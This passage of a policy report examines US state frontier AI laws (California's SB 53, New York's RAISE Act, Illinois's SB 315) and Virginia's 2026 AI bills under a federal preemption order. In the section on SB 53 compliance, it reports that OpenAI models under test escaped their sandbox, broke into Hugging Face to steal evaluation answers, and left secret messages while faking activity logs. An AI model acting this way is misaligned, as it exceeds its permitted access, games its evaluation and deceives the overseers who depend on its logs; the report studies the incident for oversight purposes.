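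States also passed laws on subjects that the order does not exempt. At least six restricted health insurers' use of AI, including Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington, and Nebraska and Connecticut both limited AI-driven pricing. Legislators therefore probably didn't choose their subjects mainly based on the order's exemptions. The exemptions probably had more influence on how Republican sponsors defended their bills and which parts they kept when the White House contacted them.

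### The split within the Republican Party

Most Republican governors and many attorneys general from both parties had signed letters objecting to the 2025 moratorium, but that was less risky than passing a bill the White House had singled out. Some Republicans still resisted openly in 2026. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said in February that regulation should be left to the states and that he would act against companies "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". DeSantis attacked his own party's leaders in the Florida House for siding with what he called the "Big Tech cartel".

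Conservative organizations also split. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) disputed Sacks's claim that states were creating a patchwork, noting that few of the AI bills introduced in 2025 had become law. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended HB 286. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Utah's leaders, supporting the bill and criticizing "unelected officials in DC" for trying to stop it.

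Polling suggests that Republican voters in Utah agreed with the bill's supporters, but the evidence is thin. Fiefia's press release, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said that 90 percent of Utah voters backed HB 286. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters in the state were more likely to support candidates who protect children and oppose preemption. Both results came from people campaigning for such laws. The institute's poll also combined two issues, and a voter who wants children protected may not care whether Congress or the state does it.

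Fiefia defied the White House and still won the Republican primary on 23 June, defeating an incumbent state senator, Dan McCay. He had criticized the AI industry's campaign spending, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he plans to keep working on AI in the Senate. The race was not a referendum on HB 286, because other Republican incumbents in Utah also lost that day, and KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) linked one defeat to anger over data centers.

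California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026, but no Republican-led state has one. The Trump administration is at least partly responsible for this partisan divide. Republicans sponsored similar bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, and no legislator voted against Utah's in committee, but the White House intervened in all three states before the bills could pass.

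## California's SB 53 and the frontier AI laws that followed

The three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, use much of the same text. California wrote it first, in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. New York and Illinois finished their versions after the order was issued.

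SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 requires neither. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. The law is also meant to give officials evidence for later laws, since companies know far more about their models than the state does.

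### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

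A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

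The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous and how it responds. It must also cover how the company protects its models from theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The state leaves each company to set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much, but a company that ignores its thresholds breaks the law.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

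Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by the theft of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

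The law also bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a problem by chance might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed this protection. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law.

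Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

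### How SB 53 treats federal standards

California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of the state's. The federal standard must be about as strict as California's or stricter, but it can come from a law, a regulation or a guidance document. A developer that chose the federal standard would not have to report separately to California, but it would violate California law if it failed to meet that standard.

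This clause makes it harder to claim that California would oppose any national standard. But it covers only incident reports, so companies would still have to publish their frameworks. The "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump's order calls for might also be too weak to qualify.

Under two other clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. For example, if a defense contract forbade a company to disclose certain tests, the contract would prevail.

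### Compliance and the attack on Hugging Face

The biggest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the main change was that a company could now face penalties for breaking its promises or misleading the public about them.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

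SB 53 faced a more serious test in July, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards switched off and the models confined to a system without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

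*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deception was left. In July it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and even less clear that an attack with limited damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena objected that the law makes companies settle such questions before they have to report, although reports are meant to help the government answer them.

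Later evidence weakens the state's conclusion. In late August, after the hearing, the research nonprofit METR published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks much more like deception. The state would still have to show an increased catastrophic risk, but a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the dangers SB 53 was written to address.

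The attack could also have violated SB 53 without being reportable. The law requires a company to follow its own framework, which must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also prohibits misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

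The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. SB 53 leaves such older laws in force, so even if the Trump administration defeated SB 53, California could still sue AI companies under laws that apply to every business.

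California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public may learn a little more in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, with names removed.

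State leaders responded to the attack by looking for ways to strengthen the law. On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside checks, kill switches and broader incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). OpenAI had also asked for a stronger law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Trump's order seems to have deterred neither Newsom nor the company.

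### How the order could reach SB 53

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described SB 53 as an immediate "top target in Washington". The signed order dropped the leaked draft's criticism of SB 53, but the Commerce Department's list must still include laws whose disclosure requirements may violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law.

If Commerce listed SB 53, California could lose its leftover broadband money. Agencies could also attach conditions to other grants, and the FCC could try to replace SB 53's reports with a weaker federal standard. The FTC's theory fits poorly with SB 53, which does not require companies to change a model's answers. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have used any of these measures against the law.

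The Justice Department could also sue over SB 53 on free speech or dormant commerce clause grounds. But no developer appears to have challenged the law, so the department has no developer's lawsuit to join. If a developer did sue, the department could join automatically, as it did in Colorado, only if the developer raised an equal protection claim.

### Whether compulsory disclosure is compelled speech

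The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and SB 53 makes companies write and publish documents. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for pregnancy centers opposed to abortion, which California had required to post notices, including one about state-funded abortions. The Court treated a law that forces someone to deliver a particular message as a regulation of the content of speech. A state can usually defend such a law only by showing that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

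An opponent of SB 53 would argue that a frontier AI framework is more like an essay than a product label. People disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and some technology executives dismissed the idea as science fiction when they fought SB 1047. A developer that shares their view must still publish how it assesses and reduces that risk. The framework also does not advertise anything or propose a sale, so the looser rules for commercial speech arguably do not apply.

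Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California, support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful material. Those assessments went to the state, not the public, so the ruling shows that confidential reports can also count as compelled speech.

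California would start its reply with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to say that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under the rule from that case, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. Few people regard it as censorship when the law requires drug companies to list side effects or employers to report workplace accidents.

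The state could add that SB 53 lets a developer describe its practices in its own words, and it can say that it thinks the risk of losing control is tiny. It can also redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security. The Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' judgments about lawful but controversial speech, while SB 53 concerns physical dangers, cyberattacks and other crimes. In *NetChoice*, the court suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

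The reply is stronger for some parts of SB 53 than for others. An incident's date and short description are facts, as are a model's release date and supported languages. The duty to explain what would make a model catastrophically dangerous is the hardest part to defend, because it calls for predictions and judgment. But the law requires companies to describe what they do about the danger more than what they believe about it, and a description of a company's own procedures is a kind of fact. SB 53 would probably survive on that basis, though the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings make this less certain than it would be elsewhere. A judge who struck down the framework requirement could leave the rest in force, because the act's provisions are severable.

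### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

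xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Forcing the company to reveal them would therefore take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also argued that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

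On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, PPC Land (2026) reported. He found the property claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had written it. He also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but this was apparently not enough to block the law before trial. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and IAPP expected much more litigation.

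The ruling modestly supports SB 53. It came from one trial judge at an early stage, so it does not bind other judges. But it shows that a company cannot get a California AI disclosure law suspended just by calling it compelled speech.

SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013 against a trade secret challenge, because companies may redact trade secrets, but harder to defend against a free speech challenge. AB 2013 requires facts about where a dataset came from, while SB 53 requires a framework explaining how a company judges dangers that may never occur. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 because information about training data is factual, a challenger could still argue that SB 53's framework is not. If the court struck down AB 2013's summaries, SB 53 would be at serious risk of being struck down too.

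### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes it as a sign of the growing conflict between state and federal policy. But Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to rewrite the act in 2026. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

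New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The original act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version replaces the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

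These changes weakened the act, but there is little reason to attribute them to Trump's order. Hochul aligned the act with SB 53, the law the draft order had singled out for criticism, and a governor trying to avoid a federal attack would be unlikely to choose that model. IAPP called the change an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead.

New York's law still differs from California's in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they must disclose who owns them. The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write rules under the act, so New York could add detail and diverge further from California without a new statute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the added oversight among the law's important departures from SB 53.

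### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois went further than California despite the order. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act's main addition as a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

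The Illinois audit fills a gap in the California and New York laws, which rely largely on companies to report on themselves. But it checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass while one that falls short of a demanding framework could fail.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Latham & Watkins reported that the maximum penalties match New York's.

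### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts legislators have considered going even further. An earlier bill, *Senate No. 2630*, copied SB 53's title and many of its definitions. A newer one, *Senate No. 3224*, would add an annual independent audit. It would also require large developers to update a report on each model's catastrophic risks at least every 180 days and compare each risk with its level in the previous report. The comparison would show readers whether a company thought the danger was growing.

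PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic had taken a different position on the proposal from other large technology companies. Two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected to audits in a related House bill because "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists to conduct them. No widely accepted body certifies AI safety auditors or decides what an audit should examine.

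METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this objection. It showed that outside experts can uncover important facts a company has not published. But OpenAI limited the investigators to events within an 18-day period and got them to agree not to judge how well its safeguards had worked. Without rules on access, a required audit could have the same limits. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives states time to write such rules, and California has begun. According to Moses, one of its newer laws creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027.

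Massachusetts had apparently not enacted its proposal by late October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Massachusetts (S 3224, proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million in an earlier bill |
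| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the final text |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Depends on the final text |
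| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties in 2028 | Not enacted |

### Whether similar laws make a patchwork

Lawyers who read the Illinois law in the same week disagreed about what it meant for companies. Levi and colleagues wrote that it added to "an emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

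The second description is more accurate for now. A developer can write one framework for all three states, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's usual deadline. It can do the Illinois audit once without repeating it for the other states. Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The extra work is mainly dealing with several state agencies and watching for new rules. Every company with these duties has more than $500 million in revenue, so the order's argument about start-ups hardly applies here.

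The complaint about a patchwork of state laws could become stronger if states keep adding duties. Illinois added audits, and Massachusetts may add frequent risk reports. A company can still comply with every state's law by following the strictest rule on each point, but its total burden then grows each time a state adds a requirement. New York's financial regulator or another state could also set audit standards that conflict with those in Illinois, which would create a patchwork in the usual sense, but this has not happened yet.

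The similarity of the three states' laws also supports a different complaint, that three Democratic-led states can set terms for the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40 percent, and developers generally offer the same models everywhere. The White House raised this objection when it warned against letting the most restrictive states dictate national policy. Supporters of preemption can make this argument even if the laws are identical, but it is about who should decide, so it supports an act of Congress more than lawsuits claiming that the states' rules conflict.

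These laws also have some support outside the Democratic Party. AEI, a conservative think tank, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks in the three states' laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Uniform laws can also share a flaw. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack would arise in all three states. Fixing the definition in one state would protect people elsewhere only if companies or other states followed, and it would make the laws less alike. States that want to avoid a patchwork therefore have a reason to leave a known gap open until they agree on how to close it.

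## Virginia's AI bills in the 2026 session

Virginia's General Assembly met from 14 January to 14 March 2026, when the order's threat to broadband money was new and no agency had explained how it would work. Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office. Several of them said publicly that the order had led them to stop or weaken AI bills, which makes Virginia an exception among Democratic-led states. No White House call or memo to Virginia's legislators is publicly known, so the state is a good test of whether the funding threat could work without direct contact from the White House.

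### The veto of HB 2094

In 2025 Virginia nearly enacted the country's second broad AI law, after Colorado's. HB 2094, from Democratic Delegate Michelle Maldonado, covered AI systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. Levi and Ridgway wrote in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (2025) that the bill would have required companies to adopt safeguards against algorithmic discrimination. Like Colorado's law, the bill counted only unlawful treatment as algorithmic discrimination.

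The Senate passed the bill by 21 votes to 19, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He wrote that it "would harm the creation of new jobs", as quoted in WMRA's *Virginia delegates reflects on potential federal moratorium on state level AI regulation* (2025). National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million. Some consumer advocates also opposed the bill, and EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) criticized its loopholes. Concern about costs was therefore enough to stop a Virginia AI bill more than eight months before Trump signed the order.

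Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship in November 2025 and succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. After the election, Maldonado said she would bring back a version of HB 2094 limited to health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia lawmaker reveals plan to regulate AI in healthcare*.

### Three tests for an AI bill

Many of the 2026 bills had to pass the House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee. Its chair, Democratic delegate Cliff Hayes, required that an AI bill not conflict with the state's Consumer Data Protection Act, cost the state much money, or clash with Trump's order, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Sponsors whose bills failed mainly blamed the order.

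WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Spanberger's office helped Hayes assess the risk each bill posed to the broadband money. Spanberger's spokesperson told VPM News that the office was working with sponsors so that AI bills would account for "recent federal actions", especially those that put the money at risk. The spokesperson also mentioned Spanberger's goal of making Virginia the top state for business, which was a separate reason for caution.

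Hayes gave three different figures for the money at stake. He told WHRO in February that $300 million was "on the hook". Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reported that he said "over $800 million" at a hearing on 23 February. Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) gave his figure in May as $1.48 billion, which is roughly the state's whole BEAD allocation. The $800 million figure, about $90 for each Virginian, best fits the leftover money that the order threatens.

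Legislators also had to guess which laws would put the money at risk. Even if the Commerce Department had published its list on time, it would have come three days before the session ended, too late to guide most votes.

Some senators thought the House was too cautious. Republican senator Bill Stanley told WHRO, "We don't have to follow what Washington does all the time." Democratic senator Stella Pekarsky said legislators should not act "from a position of fear".

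### The main bills and their outcomes

The bill summaries in the table come from the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), a packet of meeting papers that opens with that policy. The votes and outcomes come from Cardinal News' *From artificial intelligence to zoos* (2026), Williams Mullen's *General Assembly "Hot Topic" Bills* (2026) and LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). "Tabling" a bill kills it for the session, while a bill that a committee "carries over" can return in 2027.

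| Bill and sponsor | What it would have done | Outcome | Did the order change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 797 (Hayes), SB 384 (Williams Graves) | License independent organizations to check AI products for safety | Became a study; Spanberger signed it | Yes, according to Hayes |
| SB 586 (Salim) | Make health insurers disclose their use of AI and stop them relying on it alone to deny claims | Senate passed it 23–16; House committee carried it over | Very probably |
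| SB 365 (Pekarsky), HB 713 (Thomas) | Make developers of base AI models disclose certain facts about them | Senate committee carried over SB 365; HB 713 failed | Probably |
| SB 269 (Favola), HB 668 (Maldonado) | Allow AI in therapy only under a licensed provider who tells the patient | Senate passed SB 269 39–0; House committee carried it over; House subcommittee tabled HB 668 | Probably |
| HB 635 (Maldonado) | Ban companion chatbots capable of certain harmful behavior | House committee carried it over | Probably, along with industry opposition |
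| SB 796 (Durant) | Make chatbot companies respond to users in crisis and report serious harm | Senate passed it 39–1; House committee carried it over | Probably, along with drafting problems |
| SB 85 (VanValkenburg) | Let users move their social media and AI data between services | Senate passed it 40–0; House committee tabled it | Unclear |
| HB 669 (Maldonado) | Regulate chatbots that pose as licensed professionals | Died in the House budget committee | Probably not |
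| HB 1170 (Carroll), HB 1294 (Clark) | Set policies for police use of AI; make police disclose it in investigations | Failed | Unclear |
| HB 1186 (Rasoul), SB 394 (Pekarsky) | Provide guidance on AI in schools | Spanberger signed it | It probably made the law weaker |
| HB 580 (Glass) | Add AI fraud to the work of the state's consumer office | Became law | No sign of it |
| HJ 32 (Laufer) | Study AI policies at public colleges | Both chambers approved it | No sign of it |

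### Where the order made the difference

The best evidence concerns Hayes's own bills. He told Radio IQ that he turned HB 797 into a study because the order had "pretty much threatened all states" with losing broadband money. As introduced, the bill would have let organizations apply for a state license to assess whether AI models met standards for preventing injury and property damage. It would have regulated only those organizations, not AI developers, so it was unlikely to end up on the Commerce list. The study in the final text covers cost and whether any state agency could run the licensing, so practical doubts may also have contributed to the change.

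He also withdrew a bill against bots that buy up concert tickets, after the group reviewing bills with the governor's office flagged it. The bill had little to do with how AI models work, which suggests that the group was avoiding even small risks.

At the 23 February hearing, Hayes said the committee should postpone SB 586 because it might affect the federal money. The close Senate vote shows that the bill had opponents, but Hayes did not rely on their objections.

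The sponsor of SB 586, Democratic senator Saddam Salim, first defended the delay. "Concerns are real," he told VPM News after the hearing. By May he was calling the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who moved too slowly, and told Cardinal News that the state could have sued if it lost money. Hayes had other reasons to wait, as he considered many of the bills premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". But the chairman also withdrew his own legislation, which suggests he was not just looking for a pretext to stop other people's bills.

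Pekarsky's SB 365 was closer to what the order targets because it would have required developers to disclose information. VPM News reported that broadband concerns had stopped one of her two AI bills, evidently this one. The Senate committee carried the bill over on 4 February by 14 votes to 0 with one abstention, according to VPAP's *SB365* (2026). The bill had other weaknesses, since it would have created an enforcement fund and limited AI companies' defenses in court.

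The evidence is less direct for SB 269, the bill on AI in therapy. No senator had voted against it, and nobody filed a written comment on it with the House committee. The committee still carried it over by voice vote on 2 March (Virginia House of Delegates, *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda*, 2026). With so little visible opposition, the order is the most likely explanation. However, a House subcommittee had tabled Maldonado's version by only 6 votes to 4, so delegates were divided over it.

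### The chatbot bills

Maldonado's HB 635 would have required companion chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human and to follow a protocol when users mentioned suicide. She expected the order's child-safety exemption to keep the bill fairly safe from federal retaliation. She blamed its failure on the order's "chilling effect", according to Cardinal News. She later pointed to the White House memo against Utah's HB 286 as a sign that the exemption offered little protection.

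That memo came too late to affect the decisions to carry over HB 635. Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026) shows that a subcommittee recommended carrying the bill over on 4 February and that the full committee did so on 9 February, three days before the White House sent the memo. But the order was already two months old, so it could have influenced both decisions. The subcommittee also tabled a similar bill, HB 758, by 7 votes to 3.

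Industry opposition may also have hurt HB 635. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 635*, the trade group Chamber of Progress called the bill overbroad and warned that it would undermine privacy. Common Sense Media supported the bill and described teenagers who had harmed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots.

SB 796, from Republican senator Tara Durant, came closer to passing. Her original bill would have required companies to verify that users of companion chatbots were adults, according to VPAP's *SB796* (2026). The last version, Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), dropped that requirement. It instead told operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to:

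- identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and try to reduce that dependence;
- show crisis information to users who expressed suicidal thoughts;
- try to alert emergency services within 24 hours of learning that a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury; and
- report deaths, suicide attempts and other serious harm to the attorney general within 15 days.

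All chatbot operators would also have had to remind users every 30 minutes that they were not talking to a person. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000, with each day counted separately, and people harmed could have sued.

Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA, criticized this design in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). They argued that companies could detect emotional dependence only by monitoring conversations and building psychological profiles of users. SIIA asked the committee to pause the bill for further study. Neither group mentioned Trump's order.

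Some objections overstated what the last version of the bill required. CCIA said the bill would cover customer-service bots, but the text exempted companies from the main duties if their chatbots were primarily for customer service. The bill also required "reasonable" systems, not perfect ones. The privacy objection was stronger, because a company cannot detect a pattern of dependence without tracking what a user says over time. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that liked parts of the bill, noted that it was named for minors but included no way to determine which users were minors.

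The committee received the rewritten text on 2 March and carried the bill over the same day. Durant was unhappy with the delay. "Can these children wait another day?" she asked Radio IQ. "My answer is no." With less than two weeks left in the session, unresolved drafting problems could have stopped SB 796 without the order. But Hayes was also applying his broadband test, and by then legislators knew about the Utah memo. The drafting problems and the order are both plausible explanations, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

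### Bills with other explanations

SB 85 would have changed the Consumer Data Protection Act, the subject of Hayes's first test, so the committee may have tabled it without considering the order. According to BillTrack50, HB 669 was still in the House Appropriations Committee on 18 February. Because that committee deals with spending, cost is a more likely reason than the order for why the bill had not advanced.

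The order was a weak reason to reject the police bills, because it exempts states' own use of AI. HB 1294 had a more obvious drawback for local governments, because it would have let residents sue when police departments failed to disclose their use of AI. Still, VPM News listed a police disclosure bill among the session's failed bills, and sponsors mostly blamed the order for those failures.

The schools law asks education officials to gather information about AI and develop guidance on its use. Its House sponsor, Democrat Sam Rasoul, had wanted a mandate. "Our goal with this bill is not to encroach on the EO," he told Radio IQ. None of the AI measures that passed appears to put new duties on AI developers.

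The order's list of exempt subjects does not predict which bills survived. Data centers are on the list, and Spanberger signed several laws on them, including one on noise near homes and schools. Child safety is also on the list, but every major chatbot bill failed.

### How far the threat reached

Kira Allmann, the chief policy analyst for the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, said fear of losing BEAD money had "a dramatic chilling effect". She told Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that most and probably all of the session's AI bills had failed because of concerns about the federal response. "All" is an overstatement, since several AI measures passed and some of the others had separate problems. But she works for the legislature, and Hayes and several sponsors gave similar accounts during the session.

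The threat had its effect mainly in the House. The Senate passed SB 796, SB 269 and SB 85 almost unanimously after Trump had signed the order, and Hayes's committee then stopped all three. A different chairman might have let some of them through. Democrats held bills back, while Durant and Stanley, both Republicans, wanted to go ahead. Bullock had predicted the reverse, that Republican-led states would be more responsive to the threat. But Democrats ran Virginia and would have been held responsible for any lost broadband money.

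The money also mattered in Louisiana, where Democratic senator Jay Luneau dropped a bill after learning that it put BEAD funds at risk, according to slides from the Transparency Coalition, a group that promotes state AI laws. The slides, prepared for the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, described Virginia's approach as a "proactive hold".

Hayes, who also leads the commission, has promised new rules on chatbots and young people for 2027. The commission's staff studied the two main chatbot bills over the summer, and their work partly supports his view that the bills needed more time. Allmann told Hendrix that regular reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little good and can distress users in the middle of an emotional conversation. SB 796 would have required such reminders every half hour. But she warned that legislators who wait for firm evidence can miss their chance to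 act, as she thought they had with social media.

The bills that return in 2027 may be better drafted, but Hayes's third test will be no easier to apply without the Commerce Department's list.

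## The search for a federal law to replace state laws

Congress could pass a statute that specifies which kinds of state law it displaces, so that state legislators wouldn't have to guess, as they did in Virginia. Nobody would then have to prove in court that each state law conflicts with a federal rule or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Congress could also limit the displacement to certain subjects or a few years, or let states set stricter rules than the federal one, but not weaker ones.

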